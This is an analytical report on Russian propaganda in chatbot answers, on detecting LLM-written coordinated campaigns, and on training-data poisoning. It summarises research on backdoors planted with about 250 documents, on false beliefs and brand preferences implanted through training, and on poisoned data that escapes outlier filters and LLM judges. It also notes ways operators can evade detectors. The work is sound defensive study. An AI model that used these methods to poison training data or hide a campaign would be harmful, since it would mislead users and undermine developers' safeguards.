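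Language mattered much less in an earlier ISD audit, *Talking Points*, in which almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. There were 12 such answers out of 60 for Spanish and Italian, and 9 out of 60 for French and German. This doesn't contradict the Latvian result, because ISD didn't ask any questions in Russian.

The choice of chatbot matters too, but audits have ranked them differently. When answering in Russian in the Latvian study, Gemini cited hostile-state sources 57.5% of the time, Claude 41.4%, Google AI Overviews 20% and OpenAI Search 16.8%. A year earlier, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) ranked Gemini best of five chatbots and Grok worst. Re:Baltica asked only four questions, so its ranking could be due to chance, and Google has changed its models since.

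Different search engines could account for some of the gap. According to FDD (2026), Claude searches with Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. But the rate for AI Overviews, also a Google product, was about a third of Gemini's, so the index can't explain the whole gap.

The length of the source list may be another factor. Suppose each link in an answer has an independent chance *h* of leading to a hostile-state source. An answer with *n* links then contains at least one with probability

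1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *h* is 5%, an answer with three links has a 14% chance of containing at least one such source, and an answer with ten links has a 40% chance. An assistant that lists more sources will look worse even if it chooses them equally well. Reporting the share of links that lead to such sources, alongside the share of answers that contain one, would fix this.

### Grooming or data voids?

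NewsGuard took its 2025 result as evidence that the Pravda network was successfully grooming chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues disagreed, reasoning that successful grooming should make Pravda links appear across all kinds of questions. Of the 34 links in their audit, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from the researchers' own niche prompts. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network when they find no better source.

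This is good evidence against the version of the grooming theory in which the network has spread so much text that it tilts answers on every subject, but poor evidence against a weaker version, in which the network gets its claims into answers wherever no other sources compete with it. The weaker version would produce exactly the pattern in the audit. NewsGuard's staff have made this argument. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) treats the voids as gaps that propagandists exploit, and Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, titled an article *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

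Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think the Pravda network doesn't, because it copies and translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network targeting voids would concentrate on niche topics. They seem right about the operator's strategy, but the network could still affect answers, because a site that republishes everything will fill some voids by accident.

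The two explanations can also both be true, since "data void" describes the state of the web on some topic and "grooming" describes what somebody did. Both apply to an invented event, because reporters don't write about things that didn't happen. In GDI's Volnoye question, for example, no independent outlet had covered Russia's supposed capture of the village, and the only reports came from people claiming it had happened. Better journalism might have filled the gap, but there would have been no false answer to correct if nobody had made the claim.

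The Latvian study fits neither explanation well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, reaching 54.3% on history, language and minorities, and 52.9% on the positions of political parties. A shortage of pages can't explain those rates, and neither can a covert network that supplied 1% of the hostile links. The assistants cited Russian state outlets even though other sources were available. Better source selection would therefore help even if every data void were filled and the Pravda network had closed.

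Alyukov and colleagues also warn against overstating the threat. Kremlin contractors exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so they can cite an alarming audit to help win their next contract.

### Half a million answers a month

None of the audits measure how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate this for the EU. It multiplies four quantities for each country:

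1. **News visits.** The share of people who use chatbots for news, from the Reuters Digital News Report for 2025, times the population. Each user counts as one visit a month.
2. **Interest in Ukraine.** The share of news searches that concern Ukraine, from Google Trends.
3. **Answers per visit.** The average number of prompts in a chatbot session, from a study of users.
4. **Russian influence.** The share of Ukraine-related answers that Russia has influenced, which the group sets at about 18% from ISD's research.

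The result is 504,060 answers a month, including 126,710 in Germany. The American Sunlight Project calls this a conservative baseline because people who get news from chatbots probably do so more than once a month, and many questions about the war don't contain the word "Ukraine".

Google Trends is an unreliable basis for the second step because it shows only the relative popularity of search terms. In its illustration, the group gets a percentage by imagining a world with only two search terms. In practice, the percentage depends on which other topics are compared.

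The 18% figure is even weaker evidence. ISD's 300 questions were a mix of neutral, biased and openly manipulative ones, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*. Biased questions drew more Russian sources, and there is no reason to think that ordinary users ask them in the same proportion. The figure also counts citations, so if someone asks what Moscow has said about peace talks and the chatbot correctly quotes TASS, the answer counts as influenced by Russia.

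Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million Ukraine-related answers a month before the last step. Other audits' rates can then take the place of the 18%:

| Rate in the last step | Where it comes from | Answers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Citing a Russian state-attributed source, ISD | 504,000 |
| 5% | Supporting a false claim, Alyukov and colleagues | 140,000 |
| 4% | Citing a hostile-state source in Latvian, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 112,000 |
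| 1% | Supporting a false claim with a Pravda link, Alyukov and colleagues | 28,000 |

None of these rates applies to ordinary questions about Ukraine. The Latvian figure, for example, comes from election questions, and Alyukov and colleagues chose prompts that might cause trouble. The results differ by a factor of 18, depending only on what "influenced" means and who is asking.

The American Sunlight Project presents its estimate as a measure of LLM grooming and gives the Pravda network as its example. If that network supplied 1% of the hostile citations, as it did in the Latvian study, it would account for only about 5,000 of the half million answers a month.

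The first step, however, probably makes the estimate too low. If people who use chatbots for news do so weekly, there are more than four times as many visits, and the original 18% would give over 2 million answers a month. Because the two large errors are in opposite directions, 500,000 could be roughly right, but it isn't a minimum. Chatbot companies could replace most of this arithmetic with a count from their own logs.

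### What would show that a campaign was the cause?

An audit can show that a chatbot used a source, but not that the answer would have been different without a campaign. The Riga centre's work illustrates how easily the two get confused. In September 2026, before the Latvian study came out, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely made a targeted effort to poison language models around the election. Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina* reports that he based this on two tests. In one, the centre asked more than 50 questions and found Russian propaganda influencing up to 40% of the answers in Russian but hardly any in Latvian. In the other, run in another country, it found no such influence.

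In November, the centre's full study reached the opposite conclusion. Russian-language answers about Sweden had the same problem, although Sweden has far fewer Russian speakers, and hostile citations about Latvia hadn't increased as the vote approached. Sārts's reported remarks don't identify the first comparison country or the language of the test there. If the centre tested in the national language, the lack of an effect meant very little, because Swedish-language answers about Sweden also appeared free of the problem.

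The flat trend is evidence against a burst of activity timed for the election. But a network that had been publishing at a steady rate since 2023 could have affected the answers long before the first measurement, and the trend would still be flat. A time trend is most informative when the audit starts before the campaign does.

Even then, a rise could come from a change in the chatbot's search settings. To rule that out, the auditor needs a matched set of topics that the campaign didn't target. Suppose false answers go from 10% to 25% on the topics a network promotes, and from 10% to 18% on similar topics it ignores. The network can't have caused the 8-point rise on the ignored topics, so its estimated effect is the other 7 points of the 15-point rise on the promoted ones.

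Matching would also help to settle the argument about data voids. The Pravda network had spread every claim in the Alyukov study, so the study could compare famous claims with obscure ones but not promoted claims with ignored ones. GDI's questions don't allow that second comparison either. A better test would use pairs of equally obscure false claims, each with one original source and no rebuttal, where the network had copied one claim across its sites and ignored the other. If chatbots repeated both equally often, the data void would be enough to explain the answers. If they repeated the copied claim more often, the copying would have had an effect of its own.

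Claims unique to one network can help trace a chatbot's answer to its source. The five niche prompts in the Alyukov study come close to testing such claims, but the Pravda network copies most of its stories, so a chatbot might have picked up a claim from the original Telegram channel. A mistake that the network introduced, such as the machine translation that turned a French minister's surname into "the Column", would be more reliable evidence. If a chatbot reproduced an error like that, it almost certainly got the text from the network or from someone who had copied it. Asking again with web search turned off would help show whether the text had entered through training or retrieval.

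Demos's researchers attribute the Foundation to Battle Injustice's success to hundreds of technical details that make its pages visible to AI systems. Nobody seems to have tested this causal claim by publishing two versions of a harmless article, one with those details and one without. Such a test would show how much the details matter.

The most direct test is to remove the suspected source and ask again. GDI tried this by blocking 191 sites in Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the share of answers that agreed with the claims didn't clearly change. The claims may also have reached Claude through other pages, in which case counting citations had exaggerated the importance of the blocked sites. But GDI had only 34 matched answers. Detecting a fall in agreement from 35% to 25% would normally take about 330 independent answers with the block and 330 without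 it.

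## Can coordination be detected when no two messages are alike?

Software can detect coordination among reworded messages by comparing their meanings, if the campaign posts often enough. In a controlled test on Telegram, this method found every campaign whose channels pushed their story four times a day, but it mostly failed when they did so once a day. When it works, it provides evidence that someone organised the material a chatbot cited, which an answer audit can't do.

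### From single accounts to groups

Early detectors judged accounts one at a time, by features such as age, follower count and posting frequency. An operator can evade them by making each account look ordinary. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of accounts are a better target, because a campaign gets its effect from many accounts acting together.

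Detectors can still identify a single troll account by its habits. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake personas. They trained some classifiers on the sequence of each user's actions, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment, and others on the text alone. The best action-based classifier had a macro-F1 of 94.9%, against 91.2% for text. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of trolls caught, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for trolls with the F1 for ordinary users. Ordinary users made up 99% of the sample and are easy to classify, so the F1 for trolls alone was probably nearer 90% for actions and 83% for text. With only three actions per account, the gap in macro-F1 was much wider, at 91.4% for actions against 74.2% for text.

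The trolls often started threads and rarely replied to anyone. But the data come from 2015–2018, when every reply took a person's time. A language model can reply continuously, so this habit may not last. Even then, 18 of the 99 accounts behaved much like ordinary users.

### How the network method scores a channel

Most methods that examine groups of accounts follow a framework that Diogo Pacheco and colleagues published in 2021. The investigator picks a type of trace, such as links, hashtags, images or similar text, and lists which accounts shared which items. The investigator then draws a tie between any two accounts that shared the same item, and strengthens it with each further match. Groups with unusually strong ties are suspected of coordinating. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a recent use of this framework.

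Some matches are stronger evidence of coordination than others. Iannucci and colleagues divide the weight of each shared item by the number of its users minus one, so a link that only two accounts posted gets full weight and a hashtag with 101 users gets one hundredth as much. They also reduce the weight as the time between the two posts grows.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, adapted the network method to Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. For two channels *i* and *j*, they count the matching pairs of messages, *c*, and divide by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts, *n*:

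*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *c<sub>ij</sub>* / √(*n<sub>i</sub>* *n<sub>j</sub>*)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

Suppose two campaign channels each publish ten harmless cover posts a day for two weeks, plus either four campaign posts a day or one. Each campaign post matches one post on the other channel. Two honest news aggregators publish far more and often relay the same reports:

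| Pair of channels | Posts per channel | Matching pairs | Strength of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, four posts a day | 196 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Honest aggregators | 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 |
| Campaign, one post a day | 154 | 14 | 0.09 |

Without dividing by volume, the aggregators would look most suspicious, with 150 matches. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had this problem in their first tests, where raw counts ranked large honest channels above the campaign. Dividing by volume ranks the loud campaign first but leaves the quiet one below the honest pair.

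Adding up five ties helps the detector somewhat. In a campaign of ten channels, each has nine partners, so the loud campaign's channels score 1.43 and the quiet one's score 0.45. An aggregator with one lookalike would stay at 0.15, but one with four would reach 0.60. Clusters of similar channels are common in news. The same researchers' *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) notes that mainstream channels can look aligned because they report similar information at nearly the same time.

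*TeleTwin* measured real Telegram channels over one week in July 2025. Their median score was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A quiet campaign scoring 0.45 would therefore rank just inside the top tenth, and enough honest channels would rank above it to fill an analyst's shortlist.

An operator can also hide a loud campaign by publishing more cover posts. With 23 cover posts a day instead of ten, the tie between two loud channels falls from 0.29 to 0.15, level with the aggregators. The extra posts cost very little if a language model writes them.

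### Planting campaigns among 195 real channels

Nobody knows for certain which real Telegram channels coordinate, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five detectors on campaigns they invented. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts between March and August 2025. They then added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the stored data, without posting anything on Telegram, and checked whether the detectors could identify them.

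The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts for each invented channel in the style of a real one. The cover posts were reactions to that day's real headlines. The campaign posts spread fictional stories, either about an invented organisation or about something vague, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers tried 20 combinations of style, timing, size and volume, and generated each campaign three times.

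This table gives the AUC of each detector for five campaigns of ten channels. The first four campaigns posted four times a day about invented organisations, and the last posted vague claims once a day.

| What counts as a match | Copied text, spread over six hours | Reworded, posted within five minutes | Reworded, spread over six hours | Reworded and spread out, with a shared link | Reworded and spread out, once a day |
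|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Same link within an hour | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Posting in the same two-minute slots | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Similar wording within six hours | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or close timing each work only if the campaign leaves that trace. An operator with a language model can easily remove all three by rewording each post, scheduling the posts further apart and leaving out the link. Matching posts by similar wording is more robust to these changes, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels.

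The detector based on meaning uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two posts match if their similarity is at least 0.85 on a scale where identical posts score 1. Because the model handles both English and Russian, the detector also caught campaigns in which half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian, which matching by words can't do. In the pair's earlier *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), the Russian-language channel Rybar had a phrase-sharing score near zero because English and Russian posts have no phrases in common.

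At four campaign posts a day, the meaning-based detector had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign. At one a day, AUC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 when each channel also restated the claim in its own borrowed voice, but precision among the ten highest-scoring channels was only 0.10 and 0.03. Across three versions of each campaign, three of the 30 highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign in the first case and one of 30 in the second.

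Posting less often would normally shrink a campaign's audience, but that matters less if the campaign aims to fill data voids. Ten channels posting once a day would still produce 140 campaign posts in two weeks.

The test may exaggerate how easily a quiet campaign escapes detection, though. Both quiet campaigns spread vague rumours, which resemble many honest posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test a quiet campaign about an invented organisation, whose unusual name might have made the posts easier to match.

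Other features of the design could bias the results in either direction. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use old accounts. Their cover posts drew on headlines mostly from Russian state outlets, so the posts may have been less varied than real ones. The data cover only English and Russian, leaving out the Hebrew, Arabic and Persian channels that carry much of the discussion. Real operators could also adapt to the detector or combine several tactics, which these campaigns didn't do.

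### Which honest channels get flagged

To count false alarms, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign's channels. The meaning-based detector then flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels for loud campaigns, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign with borrowed voices.

That comes to about 32 real channels flagged alongside eight campaign channels, a precision of roughly 20%. If the same ten campaign channels were mixed in with 10,000 real ones, precision would be about 0.5%.

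The rate of false alarms varied across political communities. In the quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of the aggregators that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. The researchers think the detector wrongly flags channels as a campaign when they relay the same agencies or echo the same state outlets.

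Which channels are flagged most often depends on the detector and on current events. During the Iran–Israel war, the detector based on similar wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (five of only eight), but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. A platform that checked its detector for bias only once, in a calm week, could miss a bias that appears during a crisis.

These rates are also accurate only if none of the 195 real channels was coordinating, which the researchers couldn't check. Some of the state-aligned channels may coordinate with each other. If so, some of the "false" alarms were correct, and the rates understate how well the detector works. An independent aggregator that relayed the same sources could still be wrongly flagged.

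### When language models write the background too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, the "twin" of the study's title. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts for 100 channels, based on each real channel's description, eight of its posts and its usual posting rate. For another 20 channels, run by governments and state media, the simulation replayed real messages to bring in the news. The researchers then added campaign channels.

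All five detectors failed. The important change was in matching by meaning, since matching on identical text had already failed against reworded posts on real Telegram. For a loud, reworded campaign, the AUC of matching by meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant flagging more than half of the 120 other channels.

The simulated channels were far too similar to each other. With no campaign present, their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels, a difference of about 40 times. (If each post matched at most one post on another channel, the highest possible score would be 5. The simulated posts were so alike that one could match several.)

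The campaign channels in the simulation also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the formula, this alone would cut the tie between two of them to 0.08, slightly below that of the quiet campaign in the worked example. But five such ties add up to 0.40, which is well above the real median and far below the simulated one. The researchers therefore seem right that it was mainly the background that made the campaign hard to detect.

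These results don't show that the real web will become 40 times more uniform as people write with chatbots. A single model wrote the posts for every simulated channel, and all the channels reacted to the same 20 news sources with a memory of six hours. Real publishers use different models and have their own sources, and some report things nobody else has. A simple classifier could also tell the simulated posts from real ones, with an AUC of 0.96.

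A much smaller change could still matter. If honest channels' scores tripled while the campaign's stayed the same, the top tenth of honest channels would start at about 1.3. Relative to them, the loud campaign, at 1.43, would be roughly where the quiet one is now. Researchers could watch for this by measuring the same real channels every year. *TeleTwin*'s figure for real channels covers a single week, so it provides a baseline but can't show a trend.

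In one setup of the simulation, the researchers placed each campaign channel's posts in the feeds of five honest channels. The honest channels rarely forwarded these posts, but they restated the claims in posts of their own. In each of the two runs with reworded campaign posts, 15 honest channels did this, writing 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. When no honest channel followed the campaign, none repeated its claims.

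The detector flagged 11 of those 15 channels in each run, or 73%. *TeleTwin* concludes that channels influenced by a campaign are among the most likely to be mistaken for its members. The evidence for this is thin, because the detector also flagged about half of the honest channels that hadn't repeated anything. Still, a detector that compares only content can't distinguish a channel that is part of a campaign from one that was persuaded by it. The researchers suggest using account history and the direction of influence instead, which would at least show who published the claim first.

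### Tests on accounts that platforms removed

Researchers can check these simulations against real campaigns. Twitter used to publish the posts of accounts it had removed for running influence operations, and *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) counts more than 141 such datasets from 21 countries. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) pairs 26 campaigns with control accounts that had posted on similar topics.

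Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on these 26 campaigns in 2025. Methods that relied on one type of trace did badly when a campaign didn't use it. For example, counting shared retweets failed to find the Iranian campaigns. Their own method, which combined retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, ranked best on a version of precision that gives more weight to large groups. Across all six measures, it came second to a method that looked only at synchronised mentions. The main advantage of combining traces is that an investigator doesn't have to guess in advance which one a campaign will use.

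A follow-up, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asks how large a group must be before anyone can find it. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same items, they shuffle the times of the actions to see how often chance would bring the two as close together. The result is a p-value, which is small when the real timing is hard to explain by chance. They turn it into a score, −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. The average score within the group is its signal, *μ*. Practical methods can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* when

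*μ* > min{ √*n* / (*k* − 1), √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1)) }

Large groups are easier to detect because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so weak evidence from each pair adds up. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a signal of about 1.0 to be detected, while a group of 400 needs only about 0.09. These signals correspond to a typical p-value per pair of about 0.13 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one, which is just below the 0.37 that independent accounts would show. An operator could make detection harder by splitting a campaign into small cells that share nothing.

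A limit lower than the practical one holds regardless of computing power. If the signal for the group of 100 is under about 0.3, any test's false alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 34%. Combining *M* independent traces of equal strength lowers all these thresholds by a factor of √*M*. The gain was smaller on the real data because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven traces, and different traces involved different parts of each operation.

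The best version of the method had a median F1 of 0.40 across all campaigns and traces, about the same as the best earlier method's 0.39. On its best trace, reposts of the same post, it reached 0.62. The researchers improved these scores by supplying the number of campaign accounts to look for.

The study also shows that an investigator can easily find a suspicious group unrelated to the campaign. In nearly every dataset, the methods returned a cluster denser than chance would produce, whether or not it contained the operation. When the researchers pooled all seven traces, the median precision of the returned group was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they defined chance. A dense cluster is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

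Even these modest results may be too favourable. The control accounts had at most 100 posts each on the campaign's dates, which may have made the removed accounts stand out. The definitions of chance that worked best were also the crudest, under which even ordinary daily routines count as suspicious, and Iannucci and colleagues infer that the removed accounts weren't hiding among normal timing patterns. Twitter could remove only the operations it had found, so operators who hid better may be missing from the data. *TeleTwin* avoids this bias by planting its own campaigns, but these are based on guesses about how real operators behave.

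### From accounts to websites

Most of this research concerns social media, while the Pravda network mainly uses websites. Websites don't retweet or reply to one another, so several of the traces disappear, but text and publication times remain. According to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), some researchers build networks of similar texts instead of similar users, then trace each text to its author. This also works when the author is a website.

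Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, compared 18 months of articles from 4,076 news sites by meaning. They split the 29 million articles into passages of up to 100 words, grouped the passages into about 146,000 stories, and used publication dates to estimate which sites copied from which. One group of sites they found was a network of apparently local news sites that all belonged to one company, Metric Media. Grouping the passages took the equivalent of 12 days on a single high-end graphics processor, so the method is practical at this scale. However, the sites came from existing lists, which wouldn't include a site newly created for a campaign.

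Honest copying makes coordination even harder to detect among websites than among social accounts. Hanley and colleagues estimate that 60% of the stories reliable news sites picked up from elsewhere came from other reliable sites. *Infini-News* (2026), a search tool for 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, can find identical text across sites, but its developers note that such matches include agency stories as well as coordinated operations. A chain of ordinary local papers with one owner would resemble Metric Media's network in this kind of data.

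Timing is also less useful against a campaign aimed at language models. To make a topic trend, accounts have to post within hours of each other. A crawler will collect a page whether it appeared today or last month, so an operator can spread the copies of a story over weeks. The detector in *TeleTwin* looked for matches within six hours. Extending that window to 30 days would make it 120 times as long, and many of the extra matches would be innocent.

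Social accounts can still lead investigators to websites. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes a cluster of coordinated accounts on X, many with nearly identical profiles, that promoted six fake news outlets. Four of the outlets published the same content. The researchers found the accounts first, then identified the sites from the accounts' links. This method works for campaigns that promote their sites on social media, but a site meant only for crawlers doesn't need that promotion.

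Investigators who find a group of similar sites still need to learn who runs them. Server addresses and advertising codes revealed this for the Pravda network, and ownership records can do so for a newspaper chain. Comparing sites doesn't help with an operation like the Hanover Institute, which has only one site.

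## Can planted documents be found in training data?

Even a campaign with only one website has to get its pages through a developer's data processing before they can affect training. Developers can catch planted pages that look odd, repeat one another or come from a known publisher. In recent tests, filters mostly missed planted text that resembled ordinary text. The best results came from filters for images.

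### From web page to training set

To catch planted pages, a developer can first check who published them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows that this is practical at a large scale by comparing FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, with State Media Monitor, a database of state-controlled outlets. A developer could do the same with the known addresses of the Pravda network. However, the check finds only publishers that someone has already listed.

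Next, software strips out menus and other clutter, and filters discard most of the pages. In the test by Graf and colleagues, rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. An English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. The language check removed comments on French pages because of the page's language, whatever the comments said.

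Developers often train quality classifiers using Wikipedia or educational pages as examples of good text, which makes the classifiers a poor defence against a careful propagandist. For example, the imitation Wikipedia in the Social Design Agency's plans might score very well.

Deduplication removes most copies of a repeated article, but it made no difference to the planted comments, probably because Graf and colleagues compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

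Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about the world. This is expected, since a rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning.

Graf and colleagues propose several checks for planted comments but didn't test any of them. A developer could filter comments separately from the main article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls to see which pages have gained new comments. Comparing crawls seems especially promising because, at the estimated success rate, a commenter would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set.

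### Why 250 documents are hard to find

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard dataset grew with the model, from about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 260 billion. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

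The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect.

The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. One continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

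This makes detection harder because the planted share shrinks as datasets grow. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest. For a detector that catches 95% of planted documents, the table shows how many ordinary documents it would also flag at a 1% false positive rate, and how low that rate would have to be for half of the flagged documents to be planted. The calculations use an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per ordinary document. The last row is hypothetical.

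| Training data | Innocent documents flagged at 1% | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 100 million | 1 in 42 million |

Low precision matters less if the developer deletes whatever the detector flags. In this example, deletion would leave about 12 of the 250 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed. If a filter catches a share *t* of planted documents, an attacker has to plant 1/(1 − *t*) times as many to get the same number through. That is 20 times as many at a 95% catch rate, which gives investigators more to find, but a filter that catches 95% is difficult to build.

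Gibberish may be one of the easier kinds of planted text to find. Souly and colleagues took their gibberish attack from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that filters based on how predictable a text is might catch it.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They studied only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones may require more documents.

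### How many documents does a belief take?

Souly and colleagues used planted documents to make models malfunction in response to a trigger. They didn't try to plant a belief, so their study doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles would change what a model tells people about a war.

Zhang and colleagues had tested beliefs at a much higher dose. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text took one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After tuning, the models still gave the planted answers more probability than unpoisoned models did. They tried lower doses only with gibberish, whose effect survived tuning at 0.001%.

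At a dose of 0.1%, Zhang and colleagues planted 100 million tokens, about 240 times the planted text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If Zhang's team divided the tokens evenly among the 100 comparisons, each comparison received about 1 million.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar amount for planting a false fact in an existing model through further training. It typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

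DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl. At 2,000 to 10,000 pages per claim, that would be enough for 4 to 20 claims if the network devoted every page to them, but it covers far more stories than that. The two experiments on false facts also trained models that had already finished pretraining, whereas a page in a web crawl is mixed in with everything else in the crawl.

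Graf and colleagues tested smaller doses during pretraining, using preferences between two brands, such as Citroen over Renault. They reported the dose as a share of all tokens, but the number of planted tokens can be worked out from the size of each dataset, about 40 tokens per weight. This table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the model's preference for the favoured brand:

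| Model size (weights) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before tuning, about the same number of planted tokens had about the same effect on both models, even though the larger one was trained on 11 times as much text. This suggests that preferences, like backdoors, may depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the training data. But tuning removed most of the effect in the larger model, so it may take more planted text for a preference to reach users.

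The style of the planted text may matter too. The comments in the table looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily recognise. When the chat labels were removed, the text had a similar effect before tuning, but in the two largest models that effect almost disappeared after tuning. This would help detection if it held for bigger models, because the most natural-looking text would also have the least durable effect. But Graf and colleagues used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands, so differences of two or three points could be noise.

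### Filters that look for outliers

An outlier filter relies on planted text being unusual. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether it is, using the kind of data a company might collect from users to tune a chatbot. They mixed 5,040 ordinary maths examples with 100 planted ones, which were meant to make the tuned model reveal other contributors' questions rather than spread propaganda.

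Three outlier detectors were each tested on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. Five of the nine combinations found no planted examples. The best one used only the answers and found 39% of the planted examples with 37% precision, for an F1 of 0.378.

Even that result relied on information a real developer wouldn't have. The researchers set the outlier detectors to flag 2% of the examples, which matched the planted share of the original mix. The best detector also wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean examples. In a web crawl, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the few planted pages.

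### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model to read each example and decide whether it's suspicious. When Furukawa and Oprea tried this, the model caught 4% of the planted maths examples, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were planted. If it had flagged examples at random, about 2% of them would have been planted.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a judge much more information, but the judge still failed. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and collected short answers from it. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target, then tuned other chat models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a temperature conversion or a short definition, but the tuned models still named the target far more often when asked for their favourites.

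The judge was told both the target and the method, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the planted examples. A filter that looked for unusual word counts did no better. After the judge removed the examples it flagged, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% after the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. Having another model reword every answer reduced the rate only to 44%.

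The attack survived 11 defences, although a few worked in particular cases. One of these, a classifier the researchers trained on examples from the attack itself, eliminated the effect for Stalin in one model but not for the other three targets.

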